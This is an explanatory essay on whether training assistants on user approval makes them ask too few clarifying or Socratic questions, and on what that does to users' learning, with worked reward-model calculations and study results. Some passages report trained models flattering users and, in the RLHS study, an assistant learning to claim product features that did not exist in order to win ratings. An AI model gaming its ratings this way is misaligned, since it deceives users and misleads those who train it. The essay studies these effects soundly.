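# Do assistants trained on user approval ask too few questions, and does it weaken human thinking?

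## The claim, its four steps and the terms it uses

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a language model that a developer has trained to hold conversations and carry out requests. It can usually respond to a request in several ways. Suppose a student planning a poll of a large town asks, "How many people do I need to survey?" The assistant can answer directly that about 400 people would give a margin of error of roughly five percentage points. It can ask a clarifying question, which helps it find out what the user means or needs. For example, it could ask whether the poll will report a single figure for the whole town or compare young residents with old ones, since a comparison would take many more people. Or it can ask a Socratic question, which leaves the user to work out an answer that the assistant could supply. For example, it could say that a sample of 100 gives a margin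 of about ten points, then ask how many people it would take to halve that. Many people would guess 200, and finding out why the number is 400 teaches them something about sampling.

The best response depends on who is asking. A campaign worker on a deadline wants the number. A student with a statistics exam next week may be better off with the question about halving, though they may find it irritating.

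Critics say that current assistants give direct answers too often, that developers' training methods are part of the reason, and that users end up thinking less well. In *Against frictionless AI* (2026), the psychologists Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht argue the part of this case that concerns users. They use *friction* to mean the experience of difficulty on the way to a goal. They argue that moderate friction teaches people things and gives their work meaning, and that a tool which takes someone from idea to finished product without effort removes those benefits. The other part starts with how developers decide which responses a model should produce.

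### How developers train on approval

After its first round of training, on a huge body of text, a language model only continues text. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses this example to explain why developers next fine-tune the model on sample requests paired with good responses. The samples teach the model the question-and-answer format. They carry less information about which of two reasonable responses people would prefer, so developers use people's approval to teach the model that.

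In the usual procedure, raters first see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. People often find this easier than scoring each response, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the comparisons as often more reliable too. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second model whose scores predict which response a rater would pick. The assistant then writes responses to more prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

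In the standard version of the reward model, the predicted chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the gap between their scores, *r*(A) and *r*(B). The chance is 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))), so equal scores mean 50%, a gap of one point means 73% and a gap of two means 88%. If raters chose "about 400" over the question about young and old residents 73 times in 100, a well-fitted reward model would score the direct answer one point higher, and training would push the assistant toward answering directly, even if nobody intended it. Developers limit this push with a penalty that grows as the assistant drifts from its starting point, because the reward model only approximates what people want and an assistant can learn to score well on it without becoming more useful.

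Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the pairs. *Approval training* means training a model, by either method, to produce responses that raters or users prefer.

Approval comes from users as well as paid raters. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update in which the company added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an additional reward signal. After training and before release, OpenAI also tests a candidate model on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that annoyed people with questions could fail this test even if nothing in its training had discouraged asking.

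*Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Sycophancy and asking too few questions could share a cause, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formally analyses how training on preferences changes the amount of a behaviour. But they are different faults, because an answer like "About 400" doesn't flatter the user, even if the assistant should have asked a question first. Evidence that training on approval increases flattery is therefore at most a hint about how it affects the number of questions an assistant asks.

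Developers also now train on more than approval. OpenAI lists whether users like the responses alongside correctness, helpfulness, safety and agreement with its Model Spec, a written description of how its models should behave. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has a similar document. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that helpfulness does not mean "pleasing the user", and that Claude should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as to the immediate request. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the text directly in training, to create synthetic training data and to rank responses. A ranking against a document can in principle favour a response that the user would have voted down.

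Models are also trained on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, where a program, rather than a person, marks the response. Lambert calls this the newest type of training after the initial stage. The recipe for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used only about ten thousand such prompts, compared with about a million preference pairs, but reinforcement learning has since taken a growing share of the computing that goes into leading models. This kind of training could teach a model not to ask questions, for reasons unrelated to user approval. A checker that looks for a final answer gives no credit for asking for more information, and most such exercises have no user to reply.

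### The four steps

Set out in order, the critics' case is this:

1. Raters and users approve of direct answers more than of questions.
2. Training on approval therefore makes assistants ask less.
3. Users then do less of the thinking themselves.
4. This leaves them with less skill or worse judgement.

The conclusion depends on all four steps, and any one of them can be false while the others are true. Someone who is 80% sure of each step, assuming the earlier ones are true, should be only about 41% sure that all four are true.

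People may like questions more than the critics suppose, at least when a request is vague. If they do dislike questions, training may still not pass the dislike on, because a written specification counteracts it or because the comparisons contained too few questions for the reward model to learn from. Assistants may also ask few questions because the sample responses used in fine-tuning, before any ratings are collected, hardly ever contain one. On the user's side, a direct answer can free someone to think harder about something else. The student who gets the number 400 at once might spend the saved half hour on the wording of the poll, which could easily matter more. Users may also skip thinking that they had no need to practise. Zohar and colleagues acknowledge that people who have already built their skills can gain from using AI to save time, and they see the greater risk for people who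 are still learning.

The harm to users could also be real even if training on user approval isn't what makes assistants ask too few questions. If direct answers weaken students' skills, they do so regardless of why the assistant gives them. But the remedy would be different, because teaching raters to value good questions helps only if their ratings are the reason assistants ask too few.

Training on user approval may favor clarifying questions but discourage Socratic ones. A clarifying question delays the answer by one exchange, but a good one improves it, so a user who looks back over the whole conversation has a reason to approve. A Socratic question withholds something the user knows the assistant has, and any benefit comes weeks later, in an exam or at work, when the user isn't rating the assistant. A developer who rated whole conversations instead of single replies might therefore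 preserve clarifying questions without helping Socratic ones.

The two kinds of question also affect the user's thinking differently. Without the clarifying question, the student with the poll gets a worse poll but misses little practice in statistics, whereas leaving out the Socratic question doesn't harm the poll but deprives the student of that practice. Clarifying questions can still prompt important thinking, since saying what one wants is sometimes the hard part. A patient asked which side effects would be tolerable may do the most important thinking of the conversation when answering.

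### Friction, difficulty and offloading

*Productive friction* is effort or delay in an interaction that leaves the user with better understanding or judgement, and friction that only takes up time is *unproductive*. A twenty-second wait before "about 400" appears on the screen is probably unproductive unless the student spends the time guessing. Interface researchers tend to define productive friction by its purpose instead. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) describes it as a deliberate constraint that adds effort or interruption to support engagement, reflection or critical reasoning, and warns that such constraints can also add needless delay. Defining it by results is safer, because a definition by purpose includes any obstacle whose designer meant well. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) comes close to the results-based definition when it ties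 productive friction to leaving meaningful work to people, as opposed to making the AI harder to use.

*The Effortless Trap* (Brcic and Frljic, 2026) adds a useful test for teaching, which is whether the effort goes into the skill the student is building. Busywork also takes effort but teaches nothing. By that test, it is fine for an assistant to format a student's results table unless the course is about formatting tables.

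The nearest idea in the psychology of learning is the *desirable difficulty*, a condition of study that makes practice harder or slower but improves later retention or transfer (the use of what one has learned in a new situation). Examples include spreading out study sessions and recalling an answer instead of rereading it. Bjork and Bjork (2020), in *Desirable Difficulties in Theory and Practice*, trace the term to 1994 and explain the idea with a theory in which every item in memory has two strengths. *Storage strength* is how well a person has learned the item, and *retrieval strength* is how easily it comes to mind at the moment. In the theory, the easier an item is to retrieve, the less further study or retrieval adds to its storage strength, so some forgetting makes the next attempt more useful. Psychologists have tested this in many experiments that did not involve AI.

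Bjork and Bjork also stress that many difficulties are never desirable, and that a difficulty that helps one learner can be undesirable for another who lacks the background to meet it. The question about halving the margin of error suits a student who half remembers the rule, but it is just an obstacle to someone who has never heard of a margin of error. A plain explanation would help that person more. So "assistants should ask more Socratic questions" can't be right for everyone, whatever the evidence shows on average.

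*Cognitive offloading* means using an external aid to reduce the mental work a task requires. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, give the examples of tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone to remind one of an appointment, neither of which is a bad habit. Fan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction*, accept that offloading is sometimes necessary and can help by freeing attention for harder parts of a task. They worry more about people who also hand over the planning, checking and judging. For example, a student who lets the assistant calculate the sample size for a poll has offloaded a calculation, but loses the means of noticing a mistake if the assistant also decides whether a poll was a good idea and whether the result is believable.

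### Learning, performance and how to measure them

Nearly every dispute about AI and skill depends on the distinction between learning and performance, which is much older than AI. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) defines *learning* as the relatively permanent changes in behaviour or knowledge that support long-term retention and transfer. *Performance* is what an observer can measure during practice or immediately after it, and it goes up and down for temporary reasons. In the paper's example, a newcomer to a city who takes the bus to work every day gradually learns the route, but nothing shows this until they have to drive. An AI assistant can produce the reverse case, in which someone hands in work that looks excellent but could not repeat any of it unaided.

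An *unaided test* is one that people take without the AI, so it separates what they have learned from what they can do with help. Someone who will always have the assistant may reasonably care more about the joint result. But the critics' claim is about how the person's own skill changes, and good work done with the AI can't show that.

The person's own opinion can't settle it either. A *judgement of learning* is a learner's estimate of how much they have learned, and Bjork, Dunlosky and Kornell (2012) warn that people often misjudge their progress because they have a faulty picture of how they learn and remember. If people mistake ease in the moment for progress, they may give a thumbs-up to whatever made the task easy and sincerely report that it taught them a lot.

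Studies use different tests, so researchers often report the gap between two groups in standard deviations (SD). The SD measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. Suppose students who practised with an assistant average 57 marks on an unaided exam, students who practised without one average 60, and the SD is 10. The effect is −3/10, or −0.3 SD. On another exam with an SD of 40 marks, the same effect would be a gap of 12 marks. If the scores follow a bell curve, −0.3 SD means the average student from the assistant group beats about 38% of the other group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. However, in a selective class where scores bunch together with an SD of 6, the same three-mark gap would be half an SD, so a large effect size may partly reflect which students were tested.

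The steps need different kinds of evidence. Preference data, in which raters choose between a question and an answer to the same request, can show whether people approve of questions, as can ratings and usage records from assistants already in use. To find out how training on that approval affects the number of questions an assistant asks, a researcher has to train copies of one model on different signals and count the questions each copy asks. Released assistants have been through too many kinds of training for anyone to isolate the effect of one. Theory can show how ratings might penalise questions, but not by how much.

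On the user's side, records of people at work can show whether they try a problem themselves first or check the answers they get. Measuring skill requires experiments or classroom trials that randomly assign people to conditions and end with an unaided test, preferably after a delay. Measuring judgement requires decisions with a known right answer, or another standard that doesn't depend on how confident people feel. Surveys are good evidence of what people believe AI has done to their thinking, but rather poor evidence of its actual effects, because people misjudge their own learning.

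The comparison group matters as much as the test. An experiment can show that an assistant's answers harm learning by comparing people who use it with people who have no assistant. To find out whether questions would do better, the researcher needs a third group whose assistant asks them.

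## Why approval ratings could penalise questions

Approval training can discourage questions even if raters don't dislike them. It can be enough that, on a given request, slightly more than half of raters would have been better off with a direct answer. This result depends heavily on a few assumptions, so the calculation is worth doing in full.

### From votes to behaviour

The formula that predicts votes from score gaps, the Bradley–Terry model, also works in reverse, so a developer can start from the votes and infer the gap. If a share *p* of raters prefers response A to response B, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of the odds:

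*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) explains that OpenAI interpreted reward gaps this way when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

The training algorithm then looks for the assistant with the highest average reward, minus β times its drift from the starting model. (Drift here means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) The ideal solution has a simple form:

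new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to rescale the probabilities until they add up to 1. With two possible responses, this means raising the odds of the vote to the power 1/β and multiplying by the starting odds. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this two-response result, which also holds for training directly on pairs, and puts typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. At β = 0.1, a vote of 80 to 20 multiplies the starting odds by about a million. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that with no penalty on drift, the ideal assistant gives the top-scoring response every time. At typical values of β, the penalty softens this only slightly.

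### A useful question that loses the vote

Suppose 60% of the students who ask how many people to survey want one figure for the whole town (meaning A), and 40% want to compare young residents with old ones (meaning B). A right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If the assistant first asks which they mean, it then gives the right answer, but asking subtracts 0.1.

| | Answer A at once | Ask first |
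|---|---|---|
| Value to the 60% who mean A | 1 | 0.9 |
| Value to the 40% who mean B | 0 | 0.9 |
| Average value | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Share of paired votes | 60% | 40% |

Asking is much better on average, but 60% of the students vote for answering, which gives answering a reward advantage of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of answering by exp(4.05), or about 58, so a model that asked half the time before training asks about 1.7% of the time afterwards. The average value to users drops from 0.75 to about 0.61, even though every student voted for whatever served them best.

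More generally, voting favours answering when the share *p* of users who mean A is above 0.5, while average value favours asking when *p* is below 0.9, so the two conflict between 0.5 and 0.9. If a request has only two meanings, at least half of users intend the more common one, so a question can never win more votes than the best guess. With three meanings split 40, 30 and 30, the question wins 60 to 40, and the same training would push the model towards asking. The theory therefore predicts that models will ask too few questions when requests are mildly ambiguous, but not when they are very vague.

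The 1.7% is the end point of ideal training on a single kind of request, and real training stops short of that, so the figure shouldn't be taken literally. It also depends on where the model starts. A model that began by asking 90% of the time would still ask 13.5% of the time after the same training. If a model began by asking once in 10,000 requests, even a 60–40 rater preference for questions would raise the rate only to about 0.6%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that a response with zero starting probability stays at zero whatever the raters think. So if an assistant rarely asks because its fine-tuning samples contained few questions, raters who approve of questions may not change that.

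### Votes leave out how much people care

Each student who means A loses 0.1 by being asked, and each who means B gains 0.9, but their votes count the same. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general version of this. When raters differ in ways not recorded in the reward model's input, the model ranks responses by their average share of the vote against all the alternatives, a voting rule called the Borda count, instead of by average benefit. The paper gives the example of a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income American students. Training on users' votes removes this information, which is a small nuisance to most of them but matters a great deal to the rest. The paper also proves that no method can always recover average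 benefit from votes between pairs of responses, even with unlimited data.

Votes do rank responses correctly if, roughly, hidden differences between raters spread the value of every response in the same way. Clarifying questions tend to break this condition, because the value of a guess swings between 0 and 1 depending on what the user meant, while the value of asking barely changes. A question is like insurance, which most buyers would have been better off without in hindsight. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that playing down strong preferences isn't always a fault, because catering to whoever has the most extreme ones can be dangerous.

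The weakest assumption in the worked example is that a student who loses only 0.1 from the question always votes against it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, instead assume that raters choose partly at random, and more reliably when more is at stake, so vote shares partly reflect how strongly raters feel. If everyone who means B votes for the question, it wins when fewer than five in six of those who mean A vote against it. If only 80% of them do, the question gets 52% of the vote, and a model that began by asking half the time ends up asking 69% of the time. A loss of 0.1 might be a few seconds of typing, so some indifference is plausible. Gölz and colleagues still find that paired votes can lose much of the achievable average benefit in the worst case, but that is little evidence about clarifying questions in particular.

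A developer could also ask raters how much the difference between two responses matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked five people how much they would pay to swap one response for another, across more than 25,000 pairs. This took roughly 6–10% longer than plain voting. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on votes alone. In the poll example, students who mean A would pay 0.1 to avoid the question and students who mean B would pay 0.9 to get it, so the average is 0.3 in favour of asking.

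### Judging one reply, and someone else's request

So far the raters have known where the question would lead. In the classic set-up, they see only the next reply. In InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, for example, each episode ended after one response to a prompt was scored. A rater who sees only the question sees a delay and no sample size. If a quarter of the students who mean B also preferred the wrong answer for that reason, the vote would go from 60–40 to 70–30, and the trained model would ask about once in 4,800 such requests. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) states the general claim that rewarding highly rated single replies discourages an assistant from asking for clarification.

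*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024), from Microsoft Research and the University of Maryland, formalises this. A user has a goal θ and sends a request *q* that reveals only part of it. The assistant and the user then take turns until the user stops. This is a decision under partial observation, because the assistant has to act without seeing θ. The best policy maximises the expected usefulness of the whole conversation, including whatever the assistant learns along the way. Classic approval training maximises the usefulness of one reply, averaged over the goals that raters imagine users have, so it gives a question no credit for the better answer it makes possible unless raters think of that themselves.

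Herlihy and colleagues used a language model to classify 600 requests from a public collection of chats, and found that more than 23% lacked something critical to a good answer. GPT-4 mostly answered such requests directly. The researchers also tested film recommendations with simulated users who each had up to four requirements. Opening with a few questions scored nothing at first but led to better recommendations a turn later, especially when the user's request included at most one requirement. The simulated users answered every question willingly and truthfully, which real users may not do. The researchers didn't retrain GPT-4 on different ratings, so their explanation for its directness remains what they call a conjecture.

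Hired raters raise a separate problem because they didn't send the request, so they had no intention of their own for the assistant to misunderstand. OpenAI asked InstructGPT's labellers to infer the user's intention and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear, and it acknowledged that they might infer wrongly. Skipping removes some of the prompts on which a clarifying question would help most. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) found a related problem, that third parties' labels for the emotions in a text often didn't match the author's own, though emotions aren't intentions.

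If every hired rater assumes the more common meaning, the direct answer wins by 100 to 0 instead of 60 to 40. But hired raters have no intended meaning of their own, which could also lead them to favour the question. A rater who notices that the request is ambiguous faces the same choice as the assistant, with 0.6 for the direct answer and 0.9 for the question, and ought to vote for the question. Users who know what they meant don't face that uncertainty. OpenAI's instructions counted asking for clarification as helpful when a request was confusing. So whether hired raters penalise questions more than users do depends on how carefully they read, which can't be worked out from theory.

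### Socratic questions pay off too late

Suppose a direct answer is worth 1 to a student today and nothing later. A Socratic question is worth 0.8 today, since working out the answer takes effort, and another 0.5 in next month's exam. The question is worth more in total, 1.3 against 1, but a student who rates the conversation when it ends has received only 0.8. Unlike in the clarifying case, no group of students is already better off because of the question. Students could therefore vote almost unanimously for the direct answer, and at 90 to 10 with β = 0.1 the model would almost never ask. Asking students how much they would pay for the question wouldn't help much, because they will name a low price if they don't expect to benefit.

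Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, show that ratings given at the end of a conversation can reward bad advice when the benefit comes later. They trained small open models to advise shoppers, with a larger model playing the shoppers and supplying the ratings. During training, satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell below zero, often because the assistant had learned to claim features that a product lacked. When the researchers instead simulated the purchase and showed its outcome before collecting the rating, real value rose along with satisfaction.

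A student who passes an exam can't easily tell which of forty conversations helped, and may never connect the result with an irritating question about margins of error. So although a developer could in principle also delay ratings for learning until after the exam, they would be less informative than ratings from a shopper, who can see that the new television doesn't have the promised resolution. The test score would be a better signal than the student's delayed opinion, but it's hard to see where such a score would come from when people use an assistant for something that has no exam.

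All this assumes that students don't value the question at the time. Some enjoy working things out, and others ask to be quizzed. If the question is worth 1.1 to them on the day, the delay no longer matters, and ordinary ratings will favour it.

### What could cancel the penalty

Approval training does not rule out questions. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) presented human feedback as a way to teach an assistant when to ask. In its example, Alice tells her assistant to buy a diamond necklace without realising that she would then be unable to pay her rent. A human assistant would check with her first, and an AI assistant trained on human feedback could learn to do the same. Raters who agree that the assistant should check will favour the question.

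Developers can also have people or models score what happens in later turns. This deals with the single-reply problem but not, on its own, with the vote-counting problem. The students in the table already took the finished conversation into account, and the question still lost 60–40. Rating each conversation separately would help. If students give a thumbs-up to any conversation worth more than a half, the direct answer gets one from 60% of them and the question gets one from all of them. So the same users, with the same preferences, could penalise questions in side-by-side comparisons and reward them in separate ratings.

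Suppose graders follow a written specification and add a fixed bonus to the reward for any clarifying question. In the example, a bonus of 0.405 cancels the penalty, and a bonus of 0.7 raises the rate of asking from 1.7% to 95%. The same steepness that makes a slight dislike of questions so damaging lets a small bonus offset it. A bonus of ln 9, about 2.2, would even move the switching point from *p* = 0.5 to the correct value, *p* = 0.9. A single bonus works here only because everyone in the example finds a question equally burdensome. The campaign worker on a deadline and the student with a free afternoon would need different bonuses.

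Some released models have evidently learned to ask clarifying questions despite the penalty. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how far assistants support people's control over their own decisions, several of that year's newest models scored 62–81% on asking clarifying questions, while twelve older ones scored under 10%. It isn't clear from the scores which part of the training made the difference.

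### When a question deserves its low rating

The worked example leaves out that users often correct the assistant. Suppose a student who gets the wrong answer can write back and get the right one, but this reduces the value of the exchange by *k*. Answering A at once is then worth 1 − 0.4*k* on average, because only the 40% who mean B have to write back. Asking is still worth 0.9, so it is the better choice only if *k* exceeds 0.25. *k* may well be lower than that if the student only has to read a short answer and type "no, I'm comparing two age groups", but it is far higher if the student finds out after the interviews that the sample was too small.

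Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this comparison into an assistant. It lists what the user might mean, simulates the user's reply to a possible question, and estimates how much the reply would improve its next action. It asks only if the expected result, minus a penalty for asking, is better than that of acting at once. If the user can correct it afterwards, the estimate for acting includes the value of that correction. On a household planning task with simulated users, the assistant satisfied 56–59% of their preferences, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It also scored around six points higher than a version that always asked. In a separate question-answering task, when simulated users could correct answers, it often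 estimated that asking would gain nothing.

An assistant can learn from corrections without asking anything. Laidlaw and colleagues describe one that helped people build houses in Minecraft and made the walls too tall. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the others.

A low rating for a question may therefore be fair, and counting how often an assistant asks can't show that it asks too rarely. To show that, critics need cases where a wrong guess has serious consequences or the user doesn't notice it. Users who don't notice a wrong guess can't correct it and won't lower their rating because of it.

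### Ratings that may not express a preference

Every version of this argument treats a vote as evidence of what someone prefers. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that it always is. They cite decades of survey research in which people gave answers without having an opinion, or formed one on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of AI responses, they found 683 pairs of near-identical items where the same person had rated both. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of the pairs. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In a second dataset, which contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, 17% of the ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points.

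They do expect preferences to be stable when one response is clearly better. But the choice between a decent guess and a reasonable question is seldom clear, and "helpful" means different things to different people. A rater who takes it to mean "informative" will mark a question down, while one who takes it to mean "likely to get the user what they need" may not.

The effect of unstable ratings on the penalty depends on the kind of instability. Pure noise weakens it. If half the votes in the worked example were coin flips, the result would be 55–45 instead of 60–40, and the trained model would ask about 12% of the time instead of 1.7%. But raters who make up a preference on the spot may base it on something easy to judge, such as whether a reply looks finished. That would count against questions on every kind of request, including those where raters would favour a question after more thought.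 Ghafouri and colleagues did find a consistent lean in the harm ratings, where the less consistent raters judged prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Neither collection was designed to compare questions with answers, so we don't yet know which of the two unstable ratings favour.

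## What preference data and training runs do to questions

The penalty on questions in the worked examples is a prediction. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2024) looked for questions in preference data and compared one model before and after training on those data. The study is dated, since its models are from 2023, but it separated the effect of preference training from that of earlier fine-tuning.

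### A controlled comparison from 2024

*Common ground* is the knowledge and assumptions that people in a conversation share. They build it through *grounding acts*, and the researchers counted three kinds. A *clarification* checks the meaning of something already said. When a student of English described being the leader of the class, a bit like a president or mayor, the teacher asked whether that was like a head girl. A *follow-up question* asks for more information. When someone in an emotional support chat wrote that their friends were upset with them for leaving for a new job, the supporter asked whether the person was happy about the new position. An *acknowledgement*, such as "I see", only signals understanding and isn't a question. Many follow-ups count as clarifying questions in the sense used so far, because they help to find out what the user needs.

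The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support chats, one-to-one English lessons, and chats in which one person asked another to donate to charity. For each turn by the supporter, teacher or fundraiser, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point, told it to play that role, and collected its next message. This gave the model the same context as the human and kept its earlier mistakes from building up. GPT-4 labelled the acts, after the researchers had checked its labels against their own.

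They measured how often the model asked, and also whether it asked where the human did. For the second they used Cohen's κ, which corrects for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A model can ask questions exactly as often as a human teacher but at the wrong moments. Suppose each asks a question in 10 of 100 turns, but they overlap in only one. They still agree on 82 turns, the one where both ask and the 81 where neither does. Two people asking at random at those rates would also agree on about 82, so κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0. If five of the questions fell in the same turns, κ would be 0.44.

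Averaged over the three acts, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain the act. In the emotional support chats, people asked follow-up questions in 27.9% of turns and the model in 10.8%. People clarified in 3.1% of turns and the model never did. The gap was sometimes much smaller. In the English lessons, for example, GPT-3.5 asked follow-ups almost as often as the teachers (11.6% against 12.0%), though the two agreed little on when to ask them (κ = 0.17). People don't agree perfectly on this either. The researchers had two therapists or counsellors independently write the next message in 50 support chats, and κ between them was 0.36 for follow-ups.

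To find out where the gap came from, the researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on sample conversations, then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train it on pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. They saved ten copies of the model during each stage and reran the emotional support test on each. Agreement with the human supporters (κ) showed no trend during fine-tuning. During preference training it fell for all three acts, and the correlation between training steps and κ averaged R = −0.79.

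UltraFeedback's preferences don't come from people, so the researchers also tested versions of Llama 7B that another team had trained on human feedback, one with DPO and another with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Emotional support test | Follow-up questions | κ | Clarifications | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.9% | 0.36 | 3.1% | 0.48 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 20.0% | 0.18 | 0.5% | 0.12 |
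| Mistral, then DPO | 16.0% | 0.15 | 0.9% | 0.10 |
| Llama, before fine-tuning | 15.6% | 0.18 | 3.0% | 0.14 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 15.2% | 0.19 | 2.2% | 0.14 |
| Llama, then DPO | 11.2% | 0.12 | 2.1% | 0.05 |
| Llama, then PPO | 12.1% | 0.13 | 2.6% | 0.07 |

Preference training cut follow-up questions by a fifth to a quarter in all three cases, and in Llama it also made them less likely to fall where a person would have asked. The evidence on clarifications is much weaker. Their rate rose in two of the three cases, but from very few clarifications. A hundred chats of 22 messages contain about 1,100 supporter turns, so Mistral's rise from 0.47% to 0.93% is an increase from about five clarifications to about ten. The margins of error on Mistral's two κ values for clarifications are wider than the values. An R near −0.8 means that agreement fell fairly steadily, but it doesn't measure how far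 agreement fell. The researchers also began preference training from the fine-tuned copy with the highest κ, and a copy picked for a high score tends to score a bit lower when measured again.

They also told GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying and follow-up questions carefully and without overdoing it. Follow-ups rose from 10.8% of turns to 42.3%, 50% more than people asked. Their κ doubled to 0.26, so some of the extra questions came at sensible points. Clarifications rose from none to 1.2%, but their κ was slightly below zero, which is worse than random placement. A developer who corrected only the number of questions could end up with an assistant that asks too often and still fails to ask when it should.

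Human timing is a debatable standard for when models should ask questions, though. The supporters were crowdworkers who had taken a short tutorial, and the models took their role in a support chat, whereas most people who use an assistant want something done. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people working on a shared task rarely asked about ambiguous wording directly, while language models sometimes did. In one case, a model asked what "the previous one" referred to when the human partner had not. The question may have been a good one, even though it lowered the model's agreement with people.

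### Why questions lose in preference data

Shaikh and colleagues also searched UltraFeedback itself for questions. They found one in 13.77% of the preferred responses and 18.35% of the rejected ones. When only one response in a pair contained a question, that response can therefore have won at most 43% of the time. (It would be exactly 43% if no pair had questions on both sides, and any overlap makes it lower.)

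This is close to the 60–40 vote in the poll example. If these responses had lost because of their questions, ideal training at β = 0.1 would reduce how often a model asked from half the time to about 5%. Mistral's follow-up questions fell by only a fifth. Real training stops short of the ideal, but many of these responses probably also lost for reasons other than their questions. The search included every kind of question, even offers of further help and quizzes the user had requested, and didn't account for the quality of the rest of the response.

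UltraFeedback also used GPT-4 in place of human raters, and GPT-4 tends to prefer its own responses and those of models trained to respond like it, as Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. If GPT-4 mostly answers directly, its ratings could pass that habit on to other models even if no user disliked being asked a question. The results for Llama, which learned from people's preferences, are therefore better evidence for the critics' claim than UltraFeedback's percentages.

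Human preference data suggest that clarifying questions may be rated lower for indirect reasons. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) fitted a linear model to 50 automatically discovered features of responses. In a collection of human preferences from Anthropic, "implies a misunderstanding" had one of the largest weights, at −0.215. In another collection, from Stanford, minimal detail lowered a response's score (−0.172) and a more direct style raised it (+0.144). A clarifying question gives little detail and shows that the assistant hasn't fully understood, so it could score lower on these features even if no rater objected to questions themselves.

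Instructions to raters can instead favor clarifying questions. HelpSteer3-Preference contains more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 people. Under its guidelines, the best response is sometimes a clarifying question, and raters should generally prefer the response that deals with an ambiguity in the request. But they may mark a response down for ignoring an ambiguity only if the result is confusing or misleading, and not if the response follows a natural reading of the request. "About 400" follows a natural reading of the student's question, so raters could not mark it down for ignoring the ambiguity, even if the student meant something else.

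The filters on this dataset may matter more than the guidelines. Raters had to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, which include many of the requests where a wrong guess would do the most harm. Wang and colleagues also dropped comparisons on which raters disagreed strongly. This is a sensible way to guard against careless rating, but it could also remove the cases where some people want a question and others want an answer.

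*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that such cases are common. Raters disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in another, and about a fifth of the disagreements in a sample involved a request with more than one valid interpretation. Reward models trained on these data still predicted a clear winner when raters disagreed, with about as much confidence as when they agreed. The 60–40 calculation assumed that a narrow majority would produce a modest gap in scores. If it produces a large gap instead, the reward model penalises the question more heavily. One common cause is that many developers record only the majority's choice, which turns 60–40 into 100–0. That is easy to fix, but the overconfidence remained when Zhang and colleagues trained on every individual vote.

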